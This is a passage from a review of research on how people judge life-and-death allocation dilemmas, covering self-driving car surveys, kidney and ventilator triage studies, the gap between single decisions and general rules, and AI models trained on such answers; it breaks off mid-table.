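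Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Since one group had to die, visitors spared the young about three times in four. They favoured pedestrians who crossed legally, people of high status, the fit and women less strongly. They had only weak preferences about swerving and about passengers.

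Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious visitors all had the same general preferences. Preferences varied more between countries. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries.

Random clicking could not have produced such regular patterns. But they are averages over a huge number of answers, which hide how often individual visitors changed their minds. A visitor who spared the child on three days out of four would produce the same average as three visitors who always spared the child and one who never did. The visitors had also chosen to take part, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what a society wants.

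Public opinion already conflicted with official guidance. In 2017 a German ethics commission had proposed rules for self-driving cars that prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues predicted that a government that gave children no priority would have trouble explaining why, and would face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children. They did not argue that governments must follow public opinion.

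### When people may decline to choose

Visitors to the site could only say that age should not count by ignoring it in every accident they judged. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let some participants say so directly. They randomly divided 2,352 Americans and Britons into two groups. One group chose between two options, such as programming cars to save children and kill elderly people, or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat both equally.

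The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. In the second group, the equal option was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving many or few. The groups differed most on the question about sex. Of the people who had to choose, 87.7 per cent would save women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equality did so. Both groups were asked how to program cars, so the difference did not arise because one group was judging a single accident and the other a general rule.

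If the people who wanted equality had not leaned either way, they would have split evenly when forced to choose, and only about 51 per cent of the first group would have saved women. Because the groups were randomly assigned, most of the 87.7 per cent who did so must have been people who would have chosen equality if they could. Someone can consistently think that a car should ignore sex and that, if it must take sex into account, it should spare the woman. Researchers go wrong when they ask only the forced-choice question and treat the answer as a policy that people want. Bigman and Gray point out that a forced choice between Black and White pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, but that this would hardly mean people want racist cars.

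In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues from the Moral Machine team object that the first two options mention killing and the third does not. They argue that one could describe the third option just as accurately as letting the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would then choose it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This option remained popular, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

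Awad and colleagues also had unpublished slider data from their own site. After the 13 accidents, users could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning that it should make no difference. Among the 585,531 users who adjusted at least one slider, most of the strong preferences remained, including the one for the young. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint. The slider settings clearly differed from the earlier choices only for social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but set the slider to the midpoint. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own earlier choices, which may have pulled the final setting towards that position.

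A third option also has to specify what the car does. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal" treatment conflates several different things. (Bigman had offered people the vaguer option in 2020.) They start with impartiality, in the sense that certain facts about people don't influence the decision. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, ignoring their sex doesn't settle who dies, so the programmer still needs a rule. If the rule is to stay on course, the woman dies. She has been treated impartially, but without the equal chance of survival that a random choice would have given her.

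Sometimes a program needs more than one rule. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Staying on course is impartial but kills both, and choosing at random among all three options might also kill both. A sensible program would first rule out the path that kills two people and then choose at random between the other two.

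Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people whom a car should spare when the choice was between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. Participants could favour one of the two or choose an impartial rule. They chose the rule 76 per cent of the time when it was inaction, 67 per cent when it was a random choice, and 61 per cent when the car would alternate between the two kinds of victim. A hospital faces a similar choice, since it could leave a ventilator with whoever already has it or draw lots for it. Both rules are impartial, but they can save different patients.

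The results for sex and age come apart once the different versions of the third option are side by side.

| Third option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 98% | 77% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 93% | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average) | 90% | 41% |

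The samples differed, so the wording may not account for all of the change. Still, about nine in ten people wanted cars to ignore sex whatever the wording, which looks like a settled view about policy. On age, the majority shifted from favouring equal treatment to favouring saving the child. Uhlmann's students had likewise been much more willing to rule out race than age as a consideration. A government could cite a survey in support of either policy on age, depending on which version of the question the survey used.

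### Two equal projects

If people have no preference between two options, their choices between them should show no pattern. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, tested this with medical projects. Participants first did a matching task. They might read that one project would treat 100 female patients, and fill in how many male patients an otherwise identical project must treat to be equally attractive. Later, they chose between the two projects, using the numbers they had written. The researchers encouraged anyone who found the projects equally attractive to choose at random, and in the second of two studies they supplied a random number generator.

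In that second study, 409 of the Americans whose answers the team analysed wrote 100 men for 100 women, meaning that they rated the two projects equally good. If each of them had then chosen by tossing a coin, about 205 would have picked the women, and rarely more than 225. In fact, 337 chose the women and 72 chose the men. No individual choice is inconsistent, because someone who is indifferent may pick either project, but it is puzzling that so many supposedly indifferent people picked the same one.

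A very slight preference could explain this. A participant might always save a woman before a man, other things being equal, but save 101 men before 100 women. She could only write 100 in the matching task, and would then choose the women. Her two answers would be consistent, but the matching task was too coarse to detect her preference.

That explanation works less well for people whose numbers already reflected their preference. Suppose a participant writes that a project must treat 150 adults to be as good as one that treats 100 children. She has counted each child as one and a half adults, so she should be indifferent between the two projects, and rounding errors should push people like her towards the adults about as often as towards the children. Yet of 116 people who had valued children more highly, 96 chose the children, although that project treated fewer patients.

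| Favoured group | Valued both groups equally | Of these, chose the favoured group | Had valued the favoured group more, and still chose it when it was smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women rather than men | 95% | 82% | Too few to tell |
| Americans rather than Germans | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Children rather than adults | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Runners and dieters rather than smokers and drinkers | 46% | 83% | 73% |
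| Existing rather than future patients | 15% | 98% | 82% |

When the two projects were identical, participants split 47 to 53, so they had no habit of picking one side. The first study, in Sweden, produced much the same results for these comparisons, although at least a month had passed between the two tasks. The two studies differed on one other comparison, in which Swedish participants tended to choose patients who would certainly die without treatment over patients with some chance of recovery, but the Americans showed no such tendency.

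Erlandsson and colleagues attribute the main pattern to the prominence effect. People give more weight to whichever feature seems more important or easier to defend when they choose between options than when they trade the features off in numbers. In a 1970s study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, participants filled in a missing statistic to make two baseball players equally valuable, then mostly chose the one with the better batting average. Erlandsson and colleagues speculate that people want to express preferences they can justify. In the matching task, they can value men and women equally, which is easy to justify. A forced choice doesn't allow this, and helping women may then seem easier to defend than helping men.

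The matching task could also distort people's answers. People who see the number 100 next to an empty box may start from it and adjust too little. A participant who thinks 100 children are worth 200 adults might write 150, and then sensibly choose the children. Her choice would reflect her values better than her number did. The task is also hard, and the researchers excluded 170 of their 605 American participants for failing checks on attention or understanding. Without an independent measure of what people value, we can't tell which answer to correct. A health service that set priorities from the matching answers would treat men and women alike, while one that relied on the choices would put women first.

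### Differences too small to notice

Sometimes the cause of an odd pattern is easier to identify. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018) asked 82 people in London, mostly students, which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. They described each patient's health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and told participants that a gain of a given size benefited a person equally anywhere on the scale. Treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to perfect health. Four of the groups were as follows.

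| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 48 | 27 | 19 | 15 |
| Health of each if untreated | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Health each would gain | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Total health gained | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2.55 |

In a choice between two groups of patients, A and B, treating A produces 48 × 0.05 = 2.40 units of health, and treating B produces 27 × 0.09 = 2.43. The patients in B are also worse off. B is therefore the better choice whether the aim is to do the most good, help the worst off, or balance the two. Yet 58 per cent of participants favoured A in at least two of the three times they faced the choice.

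The researchers had predicted this from the similarity heuristic, a shortcut for choosing between options that differ in two ways. If the options look similar in one respect and different in the other, people ignore the first and decide by the second. Health scores of 0.95 and 0.91 look similar, but 48 and 27 patients do not, so people choose the larger group. When the options differed plainly in both respects, the same people mostly helped the worse off. For instance, only 14 per cent preferred treating 50 patients scoring 0.80 to treating 10 scoring 0.05, although treating the 50 would have produced slightly more total health.

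Small differences add up, although one might defend ignoring a difference as small as 0.04 between A and B because patients in both are nearly well. Majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to D, yet 68 per cent preferred D to A. A hospital that put these pairs to a vote would therefore get no consistent ranking. Individuals also made circular choices. Of the 79 people in the analysis, 35 per cent made circular choices of the kind the heuristic predicts, and 5 per cent made circular choices of another kind. The second figure is a rough measure of how often people make such choices by mistake.

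Some version of the heuristic best described the choices of 42 per cent of participants, and it matched 79 per cent of those people's choices. Another 35 per cent were best described as always helping the worst off. Only 5 per cent were best described as maximising total health, so it is unlikely that most people were trying to do this and miscalculating. Under the stricter assumption that everyone perceived the same options as similar, the share best described by the heuristic fell to 37 per cent.

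The display may have encouraged the shortcut, because it showed the number of patients in larger type than the health scores and did not state the gain. This supports the broader point that the way a survey asks a question can change the answer. Voorhoeve and colleagues advise researchers who want to discover people's considered values to avoid questions that invite the shortcut, but an official comparing two real treatments with similar benefits can't always avoid such questions.

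### The same kidney patients, ten times

While the researchers above all changed something about the question, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) kept it the same in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people on up to ten occasions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

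In one difficult pair in the second study, the first transplant patient was of normal weight, would gain 25 years of life, could work 10 hours a week afterwards, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The second was overweight, would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week, had one dependent and had waited seven years. The first patient was the choice in 63 per cent of all answers.

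The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked one patient eight times out of ten was 80 per cent stable, and the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. Stability was about 99 per cent for the easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed. For the controversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. A person who is 86 per cent stable, about average for the three controversial pairs in the second study, will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about one time in four. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

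Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, people took longer when they gave their less usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. A confirmation screen also let them go back and correct a slip, which they did less than 2 per cent of the time for the repeated pairs.

They may have been wavering over close calls. To measure closeness, the researchers estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, using a standard model in which the odds of choosing patient A over patient B depend on the weighted differences between them:

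log(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = weight₁ × difference₁ + weight₂ × difference₂ + …

Suppose someone cares only about years gained, with a weight of 0.1, and years waited, with a weight of 0.2. In the pair above, A gains five more years and B has waited two more, so A leads by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the model gives A a 52 per cent chance of being chosen. If A gained 20 more years instead, the lead would be 1.6 and the chance 83 per cent. As this would suggest, people's answers were less stable on hard pairs where their estimated weights put the patients close together, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of that correlation is built in, because about a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights came from the repeated pairs themselves, and someone who wavers over a pair will tend to get weights that make it look close.

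People who consider two patients equally deserving may also pick either one without having changed their minds, and Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that such people's values could be stable. Their participants could not say that they were indifferent. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, and doctors or kidney patients might waver less, or over different cases.

### Views during a crisis

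People may also have good reason to change their answers over months or years. A pandemic can teach them what a shortage of intensive-care beds is like, and officials would then need to know whether a survey from a calmer time still applies. Support for efficiency could rise because people have lived through scarcity. It could also appear to rise because researchers and officials word the principles more concretely in a crisis, asking about ventilators and named age groups instead of "the greatest benefit". To separate these explanations, Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög (2025), in *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?*, tested whether a national crisis affects public support for principles of healthcare priority and whether abstract or concrete wording shapes that support.

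Studies from the COVID-19 pandemic had mixed results. Francis and McNabb found no evidence at either of two points in the pandemic that people had become more or less willing to endorse consequentialist answers. *How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19* reports that moral intuitions did change with experience of the pandemic, and that people's decisions varied with their country, age, fear and how close in time the emergency was. These findings could both be right, because people might keep the same general attitude to saving the most lives and still judge particular shortages differently. A change in judgements between two dates is also weak evidence for an effect of scarcity, since infection rates, news coverage and official guidance were changing too.

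### Changed answers and false reasons

These researchers found that people's judgements depend on features of the question, or vary when nothing relevant has changed. That weakens the judgements' authority. If most respondents favour equality under one wording and saving children under another, an official can't cite either result as simply what the public wants. The findings don't show that anyone rationalised. Most of these researchers didn't record people's reasons, so there were none that could prove false.

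Voorhoeve and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, and the reasons given often seem to be the true ones. One participant described the similarity heuristic when explaining a choice of group A: "Because it helped 21 more people & there was only 0.04 difference". Similarity was the most common explanation for choices between similar groups, while for very different groups most people cited the needs of the worse off. Participants gave their explanations at the end, so some may have worked them out by looking at the numbers again. But their choices changed with similarity just as their reasons did. Although these participants apparently knew why they had chosen as they did, the researchers advise against trusting their choices.

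A committee member who always picks the younger patient and always cites survival odds would score 100 per cent for stability, but might be rationalising every time. A participant who gives the kidney to one patient on Monday because that patient will gain more years, and to the other on Thursday because he has waited longer, may be telling the truth on both days. The participant may have weighted the two considerations differently each time.

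If Erlandsson and colleagues are right about justifiability, their participants didn't rationalise either, at least not in the usual order. They would have been drawn to the project partly because it was easier to defend, whereas in Haidt's account people find a justification after they choose. The two processes could look identical to an interviewer who questions people only after they have chosen.

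Interviews show reasons that a bare choice leaves out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee making rules for kidney allocation and explained their thinking as they chose between patients. Two of the three pairs of patients came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that many people changed their answers to them. Most participants thought that waiting time should count, but for different reasons: some took it as a sign of urgency, some thought of the years a patient had already suffered on dialysis, and some thought it fair to keep to the order of the queue. Some would hold a patient's drinking against him because they thought it predicted how well he would look after the new kidney, and others because he had known the risk and drunk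 anyway.

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed an opinion during the conversation, and six were unsure of some judgements or thought that more information might change them. Keswani and colleagues see the changes as part of learning about a problem while thinking it through. This explanation is more flattering than whim or inattention, and it suggests that people may answer a survey before they have finished forming a view. The interviewers did not test whether the reasons people gave had produced their choices, so some of those reasons could be rationalisations.

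### AI tools trained on the answers

The reliability of such answers matters more when software will apply them to new cases. Researchers have used Moral Machine data to train AI models that predict people's moral judgements, and others have proposed using survey answers to break ties when computers match kidney donors with patients. Typically, people judge a series of pairs in one session, and the model then estimates weights that would reproduce their answers.

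In the kidney study, predictions of a person's choices depended partly on which session's answers were used. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session of the second study, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions from two models of the same person matched for about 80 per cent of pairs. Some of the mismatch arose because each model was trained on so few answers. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, the predictions matched for only 89 per cent of pairs. The remaining gap suggests that people judged somewhat differently from one session to the next.

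Models of different people agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, and Boerstler and colleagues are surprised that people agreed with themselves only a little more than with others. But they trained each same-person model on a single session, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. Having less data would have made the same-person models noisier, so the comparison probably understates how consistent people were.

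More data of the same sort won't solve the whole problem. To learn where someone draws the line between two patients, a model has to be trained on their answers to close cases, and those are the answers most likely to change. Pooling many people's answers reduces the effect of individual inconsistency, but in one of the hard kidney pairs the pooled vote was only 53 to 47. Pooling can also hide minority views, and it doesn't help a doctor who wants a tool that reflects her own values.

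The usual models may also misrepresent how people weigh a patient's features. A simple weighted sum gives a patient's third dependent as much importance as the first. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and some counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when they thought the danger of dialysis became serious. Half of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or similar adjustments for at least one feature. Several also dismissed small differences in features they considered relevant, which is consistent with the similarity heuristic. A model that copied this habit might also reproduce the circular choices it can lead to, so designers have to decide which of people's habits express their values and which are shortcuts to correct.

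An AI tool could match someone's verdicts while using criteria they would reject. If a man gives less priority to heavy drinkers because he expects them to damage the new kidney, a model trained on his choices might give less priority to anyone with a history of heavy drinking, including a recovered drinker whose prospects were excellent. Thirteen of the 20 people interviewed thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

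Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high, and modelling indifference explicitly. Designers could also let people answer that two patients have equal claims. If the tool reported these ties, the hospital would settle them by a rule it had openly adopted, such as a lottery, instead of by whichever patient someone happened to pick in their only session.

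## Judging a single case and judging a general rule

People often defend a triage rule by appealing to single cases. Someone who wants hospitals to put socially useful patients first may describe a heart surgeon and an unemployed man who both need the last ventilator, and ask whom you would save. You might approve of saving the surgeon on that one occasion and still reject a general rule that covers every case of that kind, even though choosing her seems to imply that you accept the rule.

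The pandemic surveys by Gradwohl's team and by Buckwalter and Peterson showed signs of such a split, but different people had answered different questions. In *Should you save the more useful?*, Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2020) compared the two kinds of judgement directly in eight experiments with 2,310 participants.

### The surgeon and the unemployed man

In the first experiment, some British participants imagined that a volcano had erupted on an island and that they had time to rescue only one of two people. Allen is a doctor who performs life-saving heart surgery that very few others can do. Bob has long been unemployed and is unlikely to find a job. Participants' willingness to put Allen first averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other participants judged a policy that a government was considering for a future eruption, which would first rescue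 those who contribute more to society. The policy was also illustrated with a heart surgeon and an unemployed person, but support for it averaged only 3.80, just below the neutral point.

The two versions differed in too many ways to show what caused the gap. A private person made the decision in the first version and a government in the second, and only the first gave the two people names. The wording also differed, since a rescuer who "prioritises" Allen might still go back for Bob, whereas the policy was to save the doctor rather than the unemployed person.

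Caviola and colleagues removed these differences in later experiments. They replaced the names with "Person A" and "Person B", and had either the government or a group of friends with a boat make both kinds of decision. They also tried other pairs, such as a firefighter and a telemarketer who sells vacuum cleaners, and moved the choice to a hospital short of kidneys. Across three pairs and two settings, support for the rule was always 0.8 to 1.3 points lower than support for the single decision.

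The single decisions still concerned an emergency that was already happening, while the rules concerned one that might never happen. The researchers therefore added a version in which a hospital board had to choose between two current patients and did so by adopting a general policy. In another experiment they used a very narrow rule, which applied only when a doctor and an unemployed person had the same urgent medical need for the one available kidney and were alike in age, health and family. The board could also set the rule aside if there was any other reason not to follow it.

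| Situation | Support for a single decision | Support for a rule adopted during the emergency | Support for a rule adopted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano, friends decide | 5.09 | Not tested | 4.49 |
| Volcano, government decides | 5.26 | Not tested | 4.07 |
| Kidney, broad rule | 5.18 | 4.41 | 3.28 |
| Kidney, narrow rule | 5.10 | 4.23 | 3.91 |
| Burning building, narrow rule | 5.08 | 4.00 | 3.68 |
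| Throwing one person off an overloaded lifeboat | 4.55 | Not tested | 3.69 |

Every row shows a gap between judgements of a single decision and judgements of a rule adopted in advance, although the gap for the friends was small enough to be chance. The gap appears even when the rule covers only cases like the one people had approved of. These are averages from separate groups, so they don't show how many individuals would have approved of the rescue and rejected the rule. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so differences in their values can't easily explain such a regular pattern.

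The direction of the gap is surprising. Greene has observed that consequentialism tends to appeal to students as an abstract principle until particular counterexamples put them off, but here people were more consequentialist about the particular case than about the general rule. According to one theory of abstract thinking, people judge distant or general matters by their most central values. The theory predicts this result only if equality is more central to most people than doing the most good, and Caviola and colleagues know of no independent evidence for that.

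### Fear of what a rule would lead to

A rule can have bad effects that a single decision doesn't. Somebody has to decide which occupations are useful, and may favour friends or people like themselves. Unemployed people may learn that the hospital puts them last and stop trusting it. If such effects are likely, it is reasonable to save the surgeon and oppose the rule, and a strict consequentialist might do the same. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued similarly that doctors should adopt an absolute ban on taking part in torture, although he believed torture could be for the best in some possible cases.

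Participants expected the rules to have worse long-term consequences than the single decisions, but they may have disliked the rules first and predicted harm afterwards. Caviola and colleagues suspected this and designed an experiment to test it.

Some of the 357 participants were told that the government would cancel any policy the hospital board adopted that day by the day's end, and that the board did not know this. The rule would therefore affect only the two patients already waiting. If people had opposed the lasting rule because they feared its later effects, they should have supported the one-day rule nearly as much as the single decision, but the one-day rule was no more popular than the lasting one.

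| | Single decision | Lasting rule | Rule cancelled after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 4.97 | 4.22 | 4.09 |
| Expected bad consequences | 4.68 | 5.28 | 4.83 |

People seem to have worried less about the one-day rule than about the lasting one, but not to have supported it more. This combination of weaker concern and unchanged judgement is close to what the three-part test for rationalisation requires. However, the drop in worry could be due to chance (p = .10), and given the margin of error, the one-day limit could have closed almost half of the gap in support.

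A more basic problem is that the board didn't know its rule would lapse. Participants may have objected to the board declaring that useful people come first, regardless of what happened the next day. Caviola and colleagues add that the rule might have sent a bad signal to the hospital's new administrators. Someone who opposed the rule for either reason would not have been rationalising.

Their other evidence against the fear of side effects is weaker. They argue that a fear of corruption should affect judgements when governments make rules but not when friends do, and they found no significant difference between the two. But the gap was 1.19 points for the government and 0.60 for the friends, as we would expect if people worried about corruption. An experiment with 250 people could easily have missed a real difference of that size. They also point out that the lifeboat story doesn't sort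 people into more and less useful. But somebody still has to choose who goes overboard, and a captain with a standing rule could choose people he disliked.

In the experiment with the narrow rules, participants who thought a proposal unfair or harmful explained why, writing, for instance, that it put one life above another or could start a slippery slope. The researchers found no type of reason that came up only for the rules. An objection that applies equally to saving the surgeon once can't explain why the rule is worse, though people may have felt the same objection more strongly when thinking about many cases.

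### Choices that people would rather not make

Caviola and colleagues also suggest that people dislike weighing one life against another unless they have to. On the island they must choose, because otherwise both people die. A committee that writes a rule months ahead seems to be making the same choice needlessly, and people may think it should spend the time preventing the shortage instead.

This aversion would make the gap reasonable where refusing to write the rule helps to avoid the choice. For example, a hospital that has agreed on who will go without a ventilator may be under less pressure to buy more. But if the shortage is coming anyway, someone will have to choose between the patients, and without a rule it will be whichever doctor is on duty. A person who would want that doctor to save the surgeon gains little by refusing to write the rule.

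Some of the results fit this explanation fairly well. Support for the broad kidney rule rose from 3.28 to 4.41 when the board adopted it during an emergency and so could not avoid the choice. Participants also trusted such a board almost as much as one that made a single decision (4.35 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale), and much more than one that adopted the rule in advance (3.09). But adopting the narrow rules during an emergency raised support by only about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The aversion also does not explain why people disliked the one-day rule, because that rule covered only a case that the board had to decide anyway.

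Nobody asked participants whether they thought the choice was avoidable. Researchers could tell some people that extra funding would prevent the shortage and others that nothing could. If the aversion is responsible, the second group should be much more willing than the first to accept a rule.

People may also want a human being to look at each patient. That is a good reason to prefer case-by-case decisions to a rigid rule, but a weaker reason to reject the narrow rule, which any other consideration could override.

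### Seeing the case and the rule together

Someone with a good reason for judging a general rule differently from a single case should still do so when they see both together. Caviola and colleagues showed 298 Americans the burning building as a single decision in one city, as a rule in another, or as both side by side. Showing one proposal alone is called separate evaluation, and showing both together is called joint evaluation.

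| | Single decision | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 5.15 | 4.06 | 1.09 |
| Joint evaluation | 4.57 | 4.33 | 0.24 |

When people saw both the single decision and the rule, 75 per cent rated them the same, 17 per cent preferred the single decision and 8 per cent preferred the rule. Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people can't justify the difference in ratings once they notice it. That is probably right for many of them, but others may have had a reason and dropped it because giving different answers to such similar questions looked careless. There is a similar doubt about Uhlmann's students, who gave Chip and Tyrone the same scores on consecutive pages.

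People closed the gap mostly by lowering their support for saving the doctor, which fell by more than half a point, while support for the rule barely changed. An official who reminds people of the surgeon to win support for the rule may instead make them less sure about the surgeon.

The side-by-side comparison doesn't establish which judgement is better. Perhaps thinking about the rule reminded people that the unemployed man has an equal claim, which they had overlooked in the rush to save a useful life. Or perhaps they gave up a sound judgement about an unusual case because they wanted to be consistent.

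### One child and a million

Research on charity has found a similar drop. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture, while others read statistics about millions of people facing hunger in Africa. In one experiment with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia and $1.14 for the millions. This preference for a particular person over an anonymous group is called the identifiable victim effect. It resembles the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save an identifiable person in immediate danger.

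A third group read about Rokia and the statistics together, and gave $1.43. As with the surgeon, people supported the individual less when they saw her case beside the general one. In another experiment, Small and colleagues first taught some people that donors tend to give more to an identified person than to victims described by statistics. The lesson made donations more consistent but lower overall. It cut the average donation to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, and hardly changed donations in response to the statistics ($1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it).

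These well-known results are less secure than they might seem. Maier, Wong and Feldman later ran a preregistered replication. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as a failure. Whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in their results, with a margin of error reaching only 0.3 per cent. In Small's experiment with the lesson, it had explained about 6 per cent.

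Other studies have had mixed results. In several of the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child affected people's emotions but did not make them more willing to donate. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found larger donations to identified victims, but only among people in a bad mood. Such an inconsistent effect is weak evidence for the general claim that people care about individuals and not about numbers.

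Extra sympathy for identified people would also be an awkward explanation of the gap between cases and rules. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more once a victim had been chosen, even if they learned nothing about that person. In one experiment, people donated more towards a house for a needy family when told that the charity had already chosen the family than when told that it had not yet chosen one. A rule likewise concerns patients whom nobody has picked out yet. But in the island case, both the surgeon and the unemployed man are already identified. Extra sympathy should help them equally, so it doesn't explain why support for saving the surgeon goes up.

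### Choices that match people's principles

Other evidence suggests that people's choices usually agree with their principles. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) ran a conjoint experiment with 1,998 people in North America and Europe. Participants imagined sitting on an ethics committee and judged ten pairs of patients who needed the same ventilator. Eight features of the patients varied at random. Participants had to choose a patient in the first five pairs, but could leave the choice to a lottery in the last five.

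The table gives the effect of each feature on a patient's chance of getting the ventilator in the first five pairs.

| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival rather than 20% | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival rather than 20% | +18.6 |
| Aged 75 rather than 25 | −28.3 |
| Aged 50 rather than 25 | −11.5 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
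| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Disabled | −1 (could be chance) |
| Already on the ventilator | About 0 |

Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of eight allocation principles from 1 to 6. "Best prognosis first" had the highest average rating (5.0), followed by "youngest first" (4.4), and a lottery had the lowest (2.4). Participants' ratings were also related to their choices. The effect of an 80 per cent chance of survival was 31.6 points larger among people who called "best prognosis first" fair than among those who didn't. This difference is larger than the average effect, so people who thought the principle unfair seem to have paid little attention to survival. Similarly, people who thought "youngest first" fair penalised 75-year-olds by an extra 17.5 points.

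Keßler and Krumpal conclude that underlying decision rules support people's choices. The match between choices and ratings is impressive, but participants rated the principles straight after making ten choices. Someone who had just chosen to save the younger patient several times may have called "youngest first" fair because it fitted her choices. Asking for the ratings first wouldn't solve the problem, because people might then make choices that fitted their ratings. Separating the two tasks by several weeks would be better, as Erlandsson's team did in Sweden with its two ways of comparing medical projects.

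Some of the ratings are also too easy to satisfy, because a participant can approve of two principles that often favour different patients, and whichever patient she chooses will then fit one of them. Sickest first averaged 4.2, so many people must have called both it and best prognosis first fair. Those who approved of sickest first gave an 80 per cent chance of survival only 7.9 points less weight than other people did.

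In one instance, people accepted a general rule more readily than they applied it to particular patients. On average, participants rated giving priority to patients who would have a better quality of life after recovery at 3.8, slightly above the middle of the scale. Yet those who called this fair were not significantly harder on disabled or overweight patients than those who called it unfair. Keßler and Krumpal take this as a sign of strong norms against discrimination. Participants may also not have thought of disability when they read "medical preconditions".

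These findings are compatible with Caviola's results. Suppose Ann rates saving the surgeon 6 out of 7 and the rule 4.5, while Ben rates them 4 and 2.5. Ann supports both more than Ben does, so their judgements of the case match their judgements of the rule in the way Keßler and Krumpal looked for. But each supports the rule 1.5 points less than the case, a gap like the one Caviola's team found. People's principles can therefore help predict which patient they will choose, even if nearly everyone is more reluctant to make a principle into policy than to apply it in a single case.

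The subject matter also differs. Most people openly accept that survival should count, but far fewer accept that usefulness should. In Keßler and Krumpal's study, the closest equivalent to the surgeon is the patient with children. The corresponding principle, giving priority to people likely to benefit others in future, averaged 3.7, so it had much less support than best prognosis first.

### Features people choose by and features they approve of

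Two surveys of the British public in 2020 allow a rougher comparison of this kind. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 505 people about a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. For each of 30 features, participants said whether it should count for a patient, against the patient or not at all.

Most participants thought that being pregnant (86 per cent), being about to die (86 per cent), having waited a long time (84 per cent) and having dependents (57 per cent) should each count in a patient's favour. But at least 60 per cent thought that a patient's likely future contributions to society should not count either way, which fits the weak support for Caviola's rules. Forty-six per cent thought that a past violent crime should count against a patient, compared with 21 per cent for a serious but non-violent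 one.

In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) instead asked 763 people to choose between the two patients in each pair or toss a coin. The table compares their choices with the opinions Chan and colleagues collected. The ranges cover the pairs in which a clear majority favoured one patient.

| Feature | Chose the other patient (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Thought it should count against a patient (Chan and colleagues) |
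|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of survival | 72–93% | 51% |
| Older | 71–79% | 21% |
| Frailer | 60–69% | 33% |
| Disability | 74% (profound learning disability) | 20% (moderate or severe disability) |

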